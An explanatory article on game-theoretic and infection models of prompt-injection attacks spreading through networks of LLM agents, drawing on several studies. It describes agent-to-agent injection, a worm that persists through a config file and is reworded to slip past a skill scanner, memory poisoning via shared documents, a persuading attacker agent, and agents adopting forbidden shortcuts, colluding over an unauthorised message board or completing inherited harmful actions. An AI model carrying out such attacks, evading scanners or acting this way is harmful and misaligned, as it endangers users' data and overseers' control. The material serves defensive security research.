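# Game-theoretic models of how attacks spread through networks of LLM agents

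## Networks of LLM agents and the game theory needed to study them

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) reads inputs, chooses an action, uses a tool such as a web browser or a database, reads the result and chooses again. Developers often connect several agents so that each does part of a job and passes its output to the next. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) use the term multi-agent system for two or more AI agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and interact through messages or a shared environment. They argue that security in such a system is non-compositional, meaning that agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together.

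LLM agents act on what they read, so an attacker who gains control of one agent may reach others through it. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can be used to study the contest between the attacker and the network's defender. The practical question is when the defender can set a fixed rule in advance and when the defence has to change as the attack unfolds.

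### Four agents and one bad web page

Suppose a company uses four agents to answer customer complaints. A planner divides up the work. A web worker looks up product information online. A mail worker reads customers' emails and can open the customer database. A reviewer checks what both workers write and reports to the planner, which then hands out the next tasks.

The communication graph of this system has a point for each agent and an arrow from each agent to every agent that reads its output. Arrows run from the planner to each worker, from each worker to the reviewer, and from the reviewer back to the planner. No arrow joins the two workers, but a path runs from the web worker through the reviewer and then the planner to the mail worker.

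That path matters because of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a web page or a PDF, so that the agent serves the attacker's goal. An LLM receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text, and can mistake the content for instructions. The software that usually connects agents to tools does little to prevent this. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024 as an open standard for linking LLM applications to outside tools and data. According to *TrustShiftProbe* (2026), the application by default admits a tool's response into the model's context as trusted input.

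If the web worker opens a page with a planted instruction, it becomes a compromised agent, which pursues an attacker's goal whether or not it still does its own task. If its report repeats the instruction, the instruction reaches the reviewer, then the planner, and then the mail worker, which holds the customer data and never opened the page.

Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, gave an early demonstration of an attack spreading from agent to agent. They credit two precursors from the same year, a worm that spread between users' email assistants and an image-based attack on agents that retrieve pictures. They tested a chain in which one agent read a contaminated document and others, such as a summariser and an editor, refined the result in turn. They compared an instruction that copied itself into each agent's output with one that did not, and varied how much of the message history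 each agent could see.

When agents saw only part of the history, the self-copying attack succeeded about 20% less often than when they saw all of it, and the version without copying had trouble spreading past two agents. This is because sharing the full history adds an arrow in the graph from each agent to every later one, so the attack can still reach later agents when a single agent ignores the instruction. In data theft, where at least three agents with different tools had to cooperate, the version without copying did better than the self-copying attack in longer chains that shared the full history, probably because each act of copying gave an agent another chance to make a mistake.

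Lee and Tiwari also let groups of 10 to 50 agents talk in random pairs, starting with one compromised agent. The attack reached every agent in an average of 4.7 turns in groups of ten and 6.3 turns in groups of twenty. This happened only when the planted text also inflated the score agents use to choose which memories to retrieve. Otherwise, the infection died out after about three turns. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the success rates are out of date, but the spread of an attack should still depend on who reads what in newer systems.

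The most telling result for game theory is that a defence's effectiveness depends on the attack used against it. Lee and Tiwari marked text from other agents with a special symbol, which at first stopped every attack. When they altered the attack to get round the symbol, 76% of attempts succeeded. Adding a label that names the agent behind each message brought the success rate back to zero, but only against attacks they had written by hand.

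### The vocabulary, with numbers

Game theory starts from such pairs. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2025) sets out the standard terms for security problems, which the four-agent company can illustrate.

The players are those who make choices, here the company's security engineer and one attacker. The four agents are the setting of the game. A strategy is a player's plan of action. Say the engineer can scan what is read by only one worker on each job, and the attacker can plant an instruction in either a web page or an email. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. Suppose a scan always catches the attack, an attack through an unscanned web worker is worth 1 to the attacker, and an attack through an unscanned mail worker, with its database, is worth 3. These numbers are invented, and for now the engineer loses what the attacker gains.

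| | Attack by web page | Attack by email |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the web worker | 0 | 3 |
| Scan the mail worker | 1 | 0 |

A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other side. If the engineer always scans the mail worker, the attacker's best response is to attack through the web page, and the company loses 1 each time. If the engineer then switches to the web worker, the attacker switches to email, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

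A mixed strategy, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities, ends the chase. Let the engineer scan the web worker with probability $p$. A web page then earns the attacker $1-p$ on average and an email earns $3p$. The two are equal at $p = 1/4$, where both yield 0.75. By the same reasoning the attacker uses the web page three times in four, because the engineer mostly guards the more valuable worker. This pair is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. In symbols, with $v_i$ for player $i$'s average payoff, $\sigma_i^*$ for that player's strategy and $\sigma_{-i}^*$ for everyone else's,

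$$v_i(\sigma_i^*, \sigma_{-i}^*) \ge v_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every alternative } \sigma_i \text{ and every player } i.$$

The engineer's rule is still a static defence in the sense that nothing the attacker does alters it. Randomness is not adaptation.

The game so far is zero-sum, since the company loses whatever the attacker gains. A general-sum game drops that condition. Suppose a leak through the mail worker still earns the attacker 3 but costs the company 10, because of fines. In equilibrium, the engineer still scans the web worker a quarter of the time, because that keeps the attacker indifferent. But the attacker now picks the web page ten times in eleven, and the company's average loss rises to about 0.91.

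The order of play now matters. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other sees the commitment and responds. If the engineer publishes the scanning odds and sets $p$ slightly below one quarter, the attacker, who knows the odds but not today's draw, always strictly prefers the web page. The company's loss falls to about 0.75, so announcing the defence helps here, even though people may expect secrecy to be safer. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recount that Pita and colleagues deployed a model of this type, called ARMOR, for security at Los Angeles International Airport.

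### Spread models, optimisation models and games

Writing on attacks in agent networks mixes three kinds of model, and the language of attackers and defenders can make them look alike.

A spread model has no players. It takes as given the probability that each arrow in the graph passes on the attack. If every arrow in the company's system independently passes on the instruction with probability 0.8, the probability that the instruction gets from the web worker to the mail worker along the three-arrow path is $0.8^3$, or about 0.51. Such models can be used to predict how far and how fast an attack will spread, often through a reproduction number, which is the average number of further agents that one compromised agent compromises before it is cleaned up.

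An optimisation model has one player, a defender who picks the best defence against an attacker whose probabilities of choosing each attack are fixed. If attacks in the earlier zero-sum table arrive half by web page and half by email, the average loss is 1.5 when the defender scans the web worker and 0.5 when the defender scans the mail worker. The optimal plan is therefore to always scan the mail worker, with a forecast loss of 0.5. An attacker who notices this will always use the web page, and the actual loss will be 1.

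A game lets both sides choose. The game's solution, the random scan, has an expected loss of 0.75 whatever the attacker does. The fixed plan has a lower expected loss, 0.5, if the half-and-half assumption holds. That assumption may be about right for an attacker who scatters planted text across the internet without knowing that this company exists. The random scan is the better choice when the attacker can watch and respond.

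Two systems from 2026 show how to apply the division, and why a model's name is a poor guide.

*SGTO-MAS* (Jamshidi, 2026) proposes a method for choosing which agents should work on a query. The "GT" stands for Gorilla Troops, a search procedure loosely modelled on the behaviour of gorilla groups, and Jamshidi does not present the method as a game. For each query, the procedure looks for the subset of 20 agents with the highest score, which rises with trust, past agreement and answer quality and falls with expected leaks, unsafe tool use and cost. The threat model describes an adversary who wants to maximise the chance of an unsafe answer. But this is an optimisation model, because the chance that an agent obeys a planted instruction is a fixed function of the agent's susceptibility and the instruction's strength, and the adversary never chooses a new move after seeing which agents the procedure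 prefers.

It includes a small spread model. The risk that trouble passes from agent $i$ to agent $j$ is $\psi_{ij}\chi_j$, where $\psi_{ij}$ is the dependency of $j$ on $i$ and $\chi_j$ is the susceptibility of $j$. Jamshidi sums this risk over all pairs of selected agents. The sum is not part of the selection procedure's objective or constraints, so the spread of an attack along the graph does not directly affect which agents are selected.

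In tests on 500 queries, half of them adversarial, the method used about four agents per query and matched the accuracy of running all 20 (0.842 against 0.840), with a lower risk index (0.301 against 0.389). The index is computed from risk values that the set-up assigns to each category of threat, not from the number of successful attacks. Jamshidi lists fixed threat patterns among the limitations, and this one is significant. Every run activated exactly one verifier and one tool-using agent, chosen partly on trust. An attacker who learned which agents are usually chosen could target them, and the results don't show how the method would perform in that case.

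*Game-Theoretic Multi-Agent Control for Robust Contextual Reasoning in LLMs* (Jamshidi, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2026) does present the other system, the Game-Theoretic Secure Model Context Protocol (GT-MCP), as a game. Three different LLMs answer the same query, a controller picks one answer, and only that answer may enter the shared memory that shapes later turns. The paper models this as a repeated Stackelberg game in which the controller commits to a rule for selecting answers and the attacker responds. The attacker gains 1 whenever the controller picks a malicious answer and loses some payoff for text that looks out of place.

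What runs is simpler. The controller gives each answer a trust score,

$$T_i = \alpha\,\mathrm{CCI}_i + \beta\,\mathrm{AGR}_i - \gamma\,\mathrm{CDS}_i,$$

where CCI measures how well the answer's claims rest on claims already accepted, AGR how far it agrees with the other two answers, and CDS how much it would shift the stored memory. The highest score wins, and if the winner shifts the memory too far the controller rolls back to an earlier state. Jamshidi and colleagues tune the weights on simulated attacks. They do not solve for an equilibrium at any point.

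The paper reports that no injection succeeded against GT-MCP in 500 turns, 172 of which contained attacks. Attacks succeeded in 17.8% of all turns against a single LLM without the controller, or about half of the turns under attack, and in 9.6% of all turns against majority voting among the three models. Every method faced the same schedule of attacks, which makes the comparison fair but means that nobody redesigned the attacks to beat the trust score, although the paper calls the adversary adaptive. The test therefore covers only a fixed defence against a fixed attacker, and its result is no stronger as evidence than the zero success rate that marking achieved before Lee and Tiwari adapted their attack to it. The test also reveals little about how attacks spread through networks, because at most one of the three LLMs is compromised at a time and an attack persists in the shared memory instead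 of travelling along a chain of agents.

A trust score can be part of a real game. In *Rational Trust Modeling* (2017), the players being scored choose whether to behave well based on what they stand to gain, and the designer chooses the scoring formula with that in mind. For GT-MCP, the equivalent would be an attacker who searches for malicious text that scores well on all three terms. Such a search could plausibly succeed, because the gap in trust between the winning answer and its nearest rival averaged only 0.038.

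*MAGIC* (2026) does give both sides a choice. An attacker picks a prompt, and a defender sees it and answers. In equilibrium, the defender must give the best possible answer to every prompt, including those the attacker is unlikely to send. The game has a single model and no network. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, model both players' choices on a network of LLM agents exposed to prompt injection, with general-sum payoffs. They judge a proposed equilibrium by its exploitability, the most that any player could gain by deviating from it. In the company's zero-sum game, suppose the defender always scans the mail worker and the attacker splits evenly between mail and web pages. This pair of strategies has an exploitability of 0.5, because the attacker can raise the average payoff from 0.5 to 1 by always using web pages.

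Game-theoretic models also have weaknesses. Someone has to supply the attacker's payoffs, and Zhu warns that equilibrium analysis may be insufficient where threats keep evolving and encounters are too brief for the players to reach an equilibrium. An equilibrium's guarantee also covers only the moves included in the game. A game written before Lee and Tiwari found a way around the marking symbol would have omitted that move, and the defence would have looked perfect at equilibrium.

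## Spread modelled as infection

Epidemiologists have a simple test for whether a disease will spread, and it carries over to compromised agents almost unchanged. Suppose that in each cycle of work a compromised agent contacts $k$ others, that each contact compromises the recipient with probability $p$, and that the defender cleans up each compromised agent with probability $g$. While nearly every agent is still clean, $I_t$ compromised agents in one cycle become

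$$I_{t+1} = I_t + kp\,I_t - g\,I_t = (1 + kp - g)\,I_t$$

in the next, so their number grows when $kp$ exceeds $g$. An agent stays compromised for $1/g$ cycles on average and compromises $kp$ others in each of them. The reproduction number is therefore

$$R = \frac{kp}{g},$$

and the attack spreads when $R$ is above 1.

With $k = 5$, $p = 0.3$ and $g = 0.5$, $R$ is 3. The number of compromised agents doubles every cycle, so one becomes about a thousand in ten cycles. If the defender cuts each agent's contacts to one, $R$ drops to 0.6 and the number shrinks by a fifth per cycle. Each initial compromise still leads to $1/(1-0.6) = 2.5$ compromised agents on average, counting the first.

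These are averages, and chance matters early on. A branching model accounts for chance by letting each compromised agent compromise a random number of others, which then do the same. With the numbers that give $R = 3$, an attack that starts from one agent dies out by chance about 12% of the time, so one failed attack is weak evidence that a network is safe. An attack that starts in three separate places would fail completely about 0.2% of the time.

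Growth slows once many of the agents that an attack reaches are already compromised. Pereira (2025), in *Epidemics models in Networks*, describes this with the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model. If $x$ is the compromised share of the population, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \beta x(1-x) - \gamma x,$$

where $\beta$ plays the role of $kp$ and $\gamma$ the role of $g$. When $R = \beta/\gamma$ is above 1, the share settles at $1 - 1/R$, which is two thirds for $R = 3$. When $R$ is below 1, it falls to zero. Other models give recovered individuals immunity, and then the outbreak always ends. SIS is usually the better fit for LLM agents, because deleting a planted instruction from an agent's memory leaves the agent just as likely to obey the next one.

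### Who can reach whom

A single $k$ hides the shape of the communication graph. To bring the shape in, write the graph as a contact matrix $A$, with a 1 wherever one agent can pass the attack to another and a 0 elsewhere. As Pereira shows, early spread now grows when

$$\frac{p}{g}\,\lambda(A) > 1,$$

where $\lambda(A)$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. The eigenvalue measures how fast the number of routes through the graph multiplies as the routes get longer. If every agent has exactly $k$ contacts, it equals $k$, and the simple formula returns.

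Ten agents can be connected in a star, where one hub exchanges messages with the nine others, or fully connected, where every agent exchanges messages with all the others. In the fully connected group, each agent has nine contacts, so the eigenvalue is 9. In the star, an attack can go from the hub to nine agents, but each of those can only send it back to the hub. The number of routes grows ninefold every two steps, or by $\sqrt{9} = 3$ per step on average, so the eigenvalue is 3. With $p = 0.1$ and $g = 0.5$, the reproduction number is 0.6 in the star, where the attack dies out, and 1.8 in the fully connected group, where it spreads.

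The star is still more vulnerable than its average of only 1.8 contacts per agent suggests. In a star with 10,000 outer agents, the average is about 2 and the eigenvalue is 100. Pereira proves that any graph containing an agent with $m$ contacts has an eigenvalue of at least $\sqrt{m}$, however sparse the rest of the graph is. A coordinating agent that talks to every other agent can therefore keep an attack going even when the average number of contacts is low.

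Pereira's contacts run both ways, but the arrows in a network of agents often run one way, and an attack can then sustain itself only if some of them form a loop. In the four-agent company, an attack that leaves the planner can return to it in three steps, through either of two workers. The eigenvalue therefore satisfies $\lambda^3 = 2$, so it is about 1.26. If the reviewer's text no longer reached the planner, there would be no loop, the eigenvalue would be zero, and no attack could sustain itself at any $p$. An instruction that the web worker picked up would stop at the reviewer, but one that started at the planner could still reach both workers and the customer database. The threshold shows only whether an attack can keep itself going, and in a small network an attacker may need just a single pass.

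Agents also differ in kind, and then averages can mislead in another way. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, works through a case with two classes: networked agents that can write to shared memory or send messages, and more isolated agents that still read some of what the networked ones produce. The matrix

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.40 \\ 0.55 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}$$

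gives the expected number of agents that one carrier compromises before its removal. Rows are the class of the carrier and columns the class of the recipient, with networked agents first. Clean-up is already in these numbers, so there is no need to divide by $g$.

The attack grows by moving between the two classes, although it would die out in either class alone, since 0.75 and 0.45 are both below 1. Spread within the networked class turns one carrier into $1/(1-0.75) = 4$ carriers in all. Those four compromise 1.6 isolated agents, which become about 2.9 through spread within their own class, and these compromise 1.6 networked agents. Each round trip between the classes therefore multiplies the attack by 1.6. The growth per generation is the largest eigenvalue of $B$, 1.092.

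When two classes are each below the threshold, Matsuoka's general condition for growth is that the product of the two cross-class entries exceeds the product of the amounts by which the two within-class entries fall short of 1. Here 0.22 exceeds 0.1375. Lowering the cross-class entry of 0.40 below 0.25 would stop the growth with no other change. Matsuoka's example of a controlled system lowers all four entries through message isolation, quarantined imports and faster removal, which brings the eigenvalue down to 0.381. All these values are invented, so they illustrate feedback between classes but are not estimates for real systems.

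Matsuoka calls the wider scenario "Order 66", after the command in the Star Wars films that turns a trusted army against its own side. A popular add-on or shared memory carries a dormant rule into many agents, and a later message triggers it everywhere. Because no agent needs to infect another, the attack could compromise the whole population at once even with a reproduction number of zero. A low reproduction number is therefore reassuring only about attacks that travel from agent to agent.

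### Measurements on working agents

In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements so far. They built a worm for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent with more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. A message gets the agent to copy the attacker's text into a configuration file that it loads at the start of every session. At the next restart, the agent runs the attacker's command, and a rule in the same file makes it pass the text on to others in its chat channels.

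The worm could arrive as a link to a web page, as an add-on "skill" from a public marketplace, or as plain text in a message. Zhang and colleagues tested every combination of these three routes, three malicious commands and five models, running 50 trials of each for a total of 2,250. A trial counted as a success only if the infection survived, the command ran and the agent passed the worm on. 63% of trials succeeded, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. The marketplace route succeeded most often, in 82% of its trials.

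Projecting an epidemic from the measurements required assuming a number of contacts and a clean-up rate. The table separates the measured values from those assumed or projected.

| | Kimi-K2.5 | Minimax-M2.5 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success against one target | 0.40 | 0.84 | Measured, 450 trials per model |
| New compromises per cycle | 2.0 | 4.2 | Assumes 5 contacts per cycle |
| New compromises until clean-up | 21 | 32 | Also assumes 5% clean-up per cycle |
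| Long-run share compromised, 5% clean-up | 95% | 97% | Projection to 40,000 agents |
| Long-run share compromised, 50% clean-up | 37% | 58% | Projection to 40,000 agents |

The paper's $R_0$ figures of 2.0 and 4.2 are per cycle and exclude clean-up. The threshold of 1 applies to the figures until clean-up. These are lower than the 40 and 84 that $kp/g$ would give, because Zhang and colleagues convert the rates to continuous time. In effect, the defender can then clean up an agent in the same cycle in which the worm reaches it, and growth requires $(1+kp)(1-g) > 1$.

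This hardly matters when the numbers are so far above the threshold, but near the threshold it can determine whether the attack grows or shrinks. With one contact per cycle, the average success rate of 0.63 and 50% clean-up, $kp/g$ is 1.26 and the attack grows, whereas in their version it shrinks by almost a fifth per cycle.

The paper concludes that more frequent clean-up cannot contain the worm by itself. This is true for the rates tested, which went up to half of all compromised agents per cycle. But by the paper's formula, cleaning up more than about 81% of them per cycle would stop the worm on Minimax, and more than 67% would stop it on Kimi. Whether a defender could do that depends on how long a cycle lasts, which the model does not specify.

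The measured success rate may also be the wrong $p$ for predicting spread, because it counts only cases where the attacker's command runs, and the worm can spread without that. Kimi often blocked the command at restart but still passed the worm on in 55% of trials. At five contacts, that makes 2.75 new compromises per cycle instead of the 2.0 predicted from its success rate. In a separate test on four models, Zhang and colleagues stopped agents from running the commands. The success rate fell to zero, but the share of agents that passed the worm on fell only from 76% to 70%, so a defender watching for damage would have missed the continuing spread.

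The team also measured how far the worm travels unaided, using 30 chains of up to five hops for each route. When one hop succeeded, the next succeeded 96% of the time by marketplace, 86% by web page and 74% by plain text. Every victim on the first two routes receives an identical file. On the plain-text route, each agent writes the text out again, and the wording weakens with each copy, for instance from a coordinator's order to a peer's suggestion. So $p$ can fall as an attack spreads, and an estimate from the first hop can be too high for the fifth.

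The projection to 40,000 agents goes well beyond these tests. It assumes that every installation has five contacts per cycle and the same chance of infection. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in practice, because real channels carry other traffic and people may notice a strange request. The hop rates are solid evidence that a worm can sustain itself on these models, but the curves show only how it would spread under these simplified assumptions.

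An attack can spread between agents that have no direct contact. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tests this with personal assistants that have private memories and whose users exchange documents. An assistant reads a poisoned report and stores the report's instruction in its memory. It later includes the instruction in a document it writes for its user, and another user's assistant reads that document.

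In the main version of the attack, the assistant sends each new document to the attacker's service, which inserts a fresh copy of the full instruction. This avoids the loss of wording that weakened the plain-text worm, but the attack fails if the assistant cannot reach outside services.

The tests used 36 invented workplaces and households with 3 to 12 assistants each. An AI search agent tuned the attack for each target model on 12 of these settings, and the researchers then tested it on new goals and tasks without changing the wording. In the larger simulations, the attack reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, with chains of up to eight hops.

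Here the users' working habits determine the number of contacts. An assistant received an average of 1.2 documents from other assistants in the quietest settings and 4.6 in the busiest. Without clean-up, roughly 83% of hand-offs would have to succeed for the attack to keep spreading in the quietest settings, compared with 22% in the busiest. An office can therefore become vulnerable by sharing more documents, even if its software stays the same.

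*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying et al., 2026) applies the same mathematics to a case with no attacker. A "mutation" occurs when an agent drifts into a forbidden shortcut during ordinary work, "contagion" when another agent adopts that shortcut, and "recovery" when an agent corrects itself or an operator resets it. Reports that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board prompted the work.

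A mutation can be unlikely in any one decision and still be nearly certain across a fleet of agents. If one decision in 10,000 goes wrong independently, the chance of at least one failure in 50,000 decisions is more than 99%. Whether the bad plan then spreads depends on how other agents treat it.

Wu and colleagues tested that step with 20 simulated tasks. They had a modified model start a harmful course of action and stop just before the final step, then gave the unfinished work to another model with the message "Continue". In the four set-ups that preserved the pending action in its original form, the second model did harm in 0–5% of normal tasks and 40–95% of inherited ones. DeepSeek-v4-flash carried out 40% of the harmful requests when asked directly and 85% when it inherited them. A model that passes a test of refusing harmful requests can therefore still be an effective carrier of an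 attack.

The form of the hand-off mattered more than its length. When DeepSeek received only the first quarter, half or three quarters of the earlier work, it did no harm, but it mostly stalled or timed out, so the lack of harm was not a sign of recovery.

These results are evidence about $p$ for a single hand-off. Wu and colleagues did not measure contacts, recovery or onward spread, or estimate a reproduction number. If we make the big assumption that every agent that did harm also passed the plan on, growth would need more than 2.5 hand-offs per compromised agent at the lowest rate and just over one at the highest. The low rates are also uncertain because each task was run only once, and zero failures in 20 is compatible with a true rate of almost 14%.

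Their other finding, about $k$, is that some supposedly separate test runs could communicate in the public agent-testing set-ups they examined. In one coding tool's default configuration, two agents in separate containers shared a network, and the team passed fresh messages from one to the other. An infection model's graph needs to include arrows like these, which a designer may not know about.

### Agents that share a model fail together

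The formulas so far assume that an attack succeeds or fails independently at each contact. This assumption fails when agents are built on the same model, because an attack that works on one of them is likely to work on the rest.

The worm experiments provide a check on whether repeated attempts succeed independently. The worm could make up to three attempts on each target. The first attempt succeeded against GLM-5 48% of the time, so at least one of three independent attempts should have succeeded 86% of the time, but the actual figure was 56%. For DeepSeek-V3.2, independence predicts 90%, and Zhang and colleagues measured 78%. A refusal depends partly on chance and partly on factors that stay the same between attempts, such as the model and the type of attack. Other agents on the same model share those factors.

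Correlation can change what a defender should expect even when the average $p$ stays the same. Suppose that $p = 0.3$ means that 30% of attacks work on every agent and 70% work on none. With five contacts and 50% clean-up, the average reproduction number is still 3, but 70% of attacks do not spread and the rest spread with $R = 10$. In the SIS model, an attack with $R = 10$ leaves 90% of agents compromised, compared with two thirds for $R = 3$. Correlation also raises the attack's chance of getting from the company's web worker to its mail worker, from 51% to 80% if the three arrows all succeed or fail together.

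Shared models are common. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 15 published designs for LLM agents that trade on financial markets, 12 of which used the GPT-4 family. Several of the released programs have since added newer models, but using models from different companies may not add much diversity. The paper cites a comparison of more than 350 LLMs, which found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, even across companies.

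Wang and Saxena also measured the effects of agents behaving alike. They gave three current models a fake headline about an investigation into a company whose shares the models held. Two sold every time and the third sold in 77% of cases, nearly always the whole position. Wang and Saxena then simulated a market of agents that behaved this way. With 400 agents, the headline caused a crash of at least 5% in every run, even when the three models were mixed. When each agent made decisions on its own schedule, between one and ten minutes apart, only 13% of runs crashed. With 600 agents on such schedules, 97% did.

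The trading agents here read the same false report and believed it. None infected another or obeyed a planted instruction. An infection model that counts only messages between agents would give this attack a reproduction number of zero, as it would for a dormant rule that a broadcast activates. It also cannot represent an agent that partly believes a report, which opinion models can do.

### When the two sides choose the numbers

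In these experiments people set $k$, $p$ and $g$, often in response to what the other side had done.

The clearest case is Zhang and colleagues' attempt to move their worm to Hermes Agent, a separate framework with a scanner that checks new skills for suspicious commands. The scanner blocked the original worm every time, so an estimate of $p$ at that point would have been zero. The team then reworded the skills to avoid the patterns the scanner looks for. Every new version passed, and the worm succeeded in 57% of trials. At five contacts per cycle, that raises new compromises per cycle from zero to 2.85.

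Defenders can also change $p$. Adding the strictest security instructions that Zhang and colleagues found in public templates lowered the worm's success rate from 65% to 37%, which still gives 1.85 new compromises per cycle at five contacts. Running the agent's tools in a sandbox, which discards changes to the configuration file when the session ends, lowered the rate to zero. OpenClaw already includes a sandbox setting, but none of the 14 active deployments whose configurations the team found online had turned it on, which a model with a fixed $p$ can't explain.

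The numbers may also depend on one another. Suppose a worm that contacts more agents is easier to notice, so that, with invented values, $g = 0.05 + 0.02k^2$ and $p$ is still 0.3. At five contacts per cycle, the defender cleans up 55% of compromised agents per cycle and $R$ is about 2.7. At two contacts, the clean-up rate is only 13% and $R$ is about 4.6. A defender who had studied the five-contact worm might limit every agent to three contacts and, assuming clean-up stayed at 55%, forecast that $R$ would drop to 1.6. But an attacker who can choose would use two contacts, so the limit would have no effect. To find the best limit, the defender has to work out the attacker's best response to each one, which makes the problem a Stackelberg game.

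Even a small $p$ can be enough for an outbreak if the attacker finds a channel with enough readers. In one benchmark of models from earlier in 2026, planted instructions succeeded against the most resistant model in 10.7% of cases. Wang and Saxena point out that, at this rate, one compromised agent could still start an outbreak through a channel with ten readers, since $10 \times 0.107$ is just above 1.

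Cutting contacts from five to one, the defence that worked at the start, has the same weakness. It brought $R$ down to 0.6 because $p$ was 0.3. With 50% clean-up, it fails once an attacker gets $p$ above 0.5, and the worm exceeded that value on four of the five models. To be safe at every $p$ up to 1, the defender would need to keep $k$ below $g$, which here means less than one contact every two cycles. This limit could stay the same however the attacker reworded the message, provided the attacker could not add contacts or slow the clean-up. But agents that exchange so few messages can do little work together, and the infection model does not account for that loss.

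## Spread modelled as persuasion

A compromised agent can mislead a group without getting any other agent to obey a planted instruction. Suppose six agents discuss whether an invoice is genuine, and one, controlled by an attacker, keeps insisting that it is. The other five follow their own instructions, which tell them to consider the other agents' answers and update their own. If they accept the false claim and approve the payment, the attack has worked, although a scan for planted instructions would find nothing.

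*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that spread by persuasion. The attacker controls one agent but cannot rewrite the others' instructions, change who talks to whom or speak out of turn. Each agent holds a belief between 0 and 1 that can shift a little with every message, unlike in an infection model.

### How beliefs settle

Abedini and colleagues use a rule that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen proposed in 1990 to describe how people in a group change their minds. Agent $i$'s belief in the next round is

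$$b_i(t+1) = s_i\,b_i(0) + (1-s_i)\,a_i\,b_i(t) + (1-s_i)(1-a_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\,b_j(t).$$

The term with $b_i(0)$ pulls the agent back to its prior, the belief it formed before hearing from anyone, and $s_i$ is its stubbornness. The term with $b_i(t)$ is the agent's last belief, and $a_i$ sets how much of it the agent keeps. The sum combines its neighbours' beliefs, where $w_{ij}$ is the weight agent $i$ gives to agent $j$. These weights add up to 1.

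Beliefs have settled when another round leaves them unchanged. Write the beliefs as a vector $b^*$, the stubbornness values as a diagonal matrix $S$, and the weights on last beliefs and neighbours together as a matrix $M$. Then $b^* = S\,b(0) + (I-S)M\,b^*$, and solving for $b^*$ gives

$$b^* = \big(I-(I-S)M\big)^{-1}S\,b(0).$$

According to *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), beliefs converge to an equilibrium if the graph connects every agent to every other, directly or through intermediaries, and at least one agent has some stubbornness. Each final belief is then a weighted average of the priors. Under these conditions the largest eigenvalue of $(I-S)M$ is below 1, which means that beliefs settle but not that the attack dies out, since they may settle where the attacker wants them.

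Take an attacker who never moves from belief 1. The benign agents are identical: they start at 0, have stubbornness $s$, keep no weight on their last belief, and put weight $w$ on the attacker and $1-w$ on one another. They always share the same belief $x$, which settles when $x = (1-s)\,[\,w + (1-w)x\,]$, so

$$x = \frac{(1-s)\,w}{1-(1-s)(1-w)}.$$

In a group of six, an agent that weighs its five colleagues equally has $w = 0.2$. With $s = 0$, the formula gives $x = 1$, so a single attacker eventually convinces everyone completely. Cutting $w$ to 0.05 reduces the belief after ten rounds from 0.89 to 0.40, but it still approaches 1. With $s = 0.1$, the agents settle at about 0.64, and cutting $w$ to 0.05 lowers that to about 0.31.

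Only 0.18 of the 0.64 comes directly from the attacker. The rest comes from benign agents repeating to one another claims the attacker persuaded them of. Their belief ends up above one half whenever $w$ exceeds $s/(1-s)$, which is one ninth at $s = 0.1$.

Updating slowly lowers an agent's final belief only if the agent is also stubborn. With $s = 0$, agents that keep half their last belief each round still end at 1. With $s = 0.1$, keeping half lowers the final belief from 0.64 to 0.47, because the prior keeps its full weight while the weight on colleagues' beliefs is halved.

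### The same rule as a game

Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012), in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?*, show that beliefs which settle in this way form a Nash equilibrium. In their game, each agent chooses a belief $z_i$ and pays

$$\big(z_i - b_i(0)\big)^2 + \sum_j c_{ij}\,(z_i - z_j)^2,$$

a cost for leaving its prior plus a cost for disagreeing with each neighbour, where $c_{ij}$ is how much agreement with $j$ matters. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest belief:

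$$z_i = \frac{b_i(0) + \sum_j c_{ij}\,z_j}{1 + \sum_j c_{ij}}.$$

This is the Friedkin-Johnsen rule with $a_i = 0$ and stubbornness $1/(1+\sum_j c_{ij})$. Each round of averaging is therefore a round of best responses, and the point where averaging stops is the game's only Nash equilibrium. An agent with a stubbornness of 0.1 puts nine times as much weight on agreeing with other agents as on keeping its prior.

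Bindel and colleagues then compare the total cost at equilibrium with the lowest total cost that any set of beliefs could give. The ratio is at most 9/8 if influence between each pair of agents is equally strong in both directions, but it has no upper bound if influence can run one way. In their example, a leader with prior 1 listens to nobody, and $n-1$ followers with prior 0 listen only to the leader. The followers settle at 1/2, for a total cost of $(n-1)/2$, although the leader could reduce the total to 1 or less by moving to 0. If the leader listens to one follower, the leader settles at 2/3 and the followers at 1/3.

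The attacker in a network of LLM agents is a leader who will never start listening, so this repair is unavailable. The game's cost also measures only disagreement, not truth, so agents with no stubbornness who have all accepted the attacker's claim have zero cost. The game explains why agents drift toward the attacker, but a defender needs a payoff that depends on whether the group gets the right answer.

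### Attacks on discussions between LLM agents

Abedini and colleagues tested the theory on groups of four, six and eight agents, with one attacker in each group. They used six models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The agents answered 200 multiple-choice questions, 100 on common sense and 100 on which software tool suits a request. Each agent first answered alone, then exchanged messages for ten rounds and reported a probability for every option in each round. The attacker received a random wrong answer and instructions to defend it as its own view.

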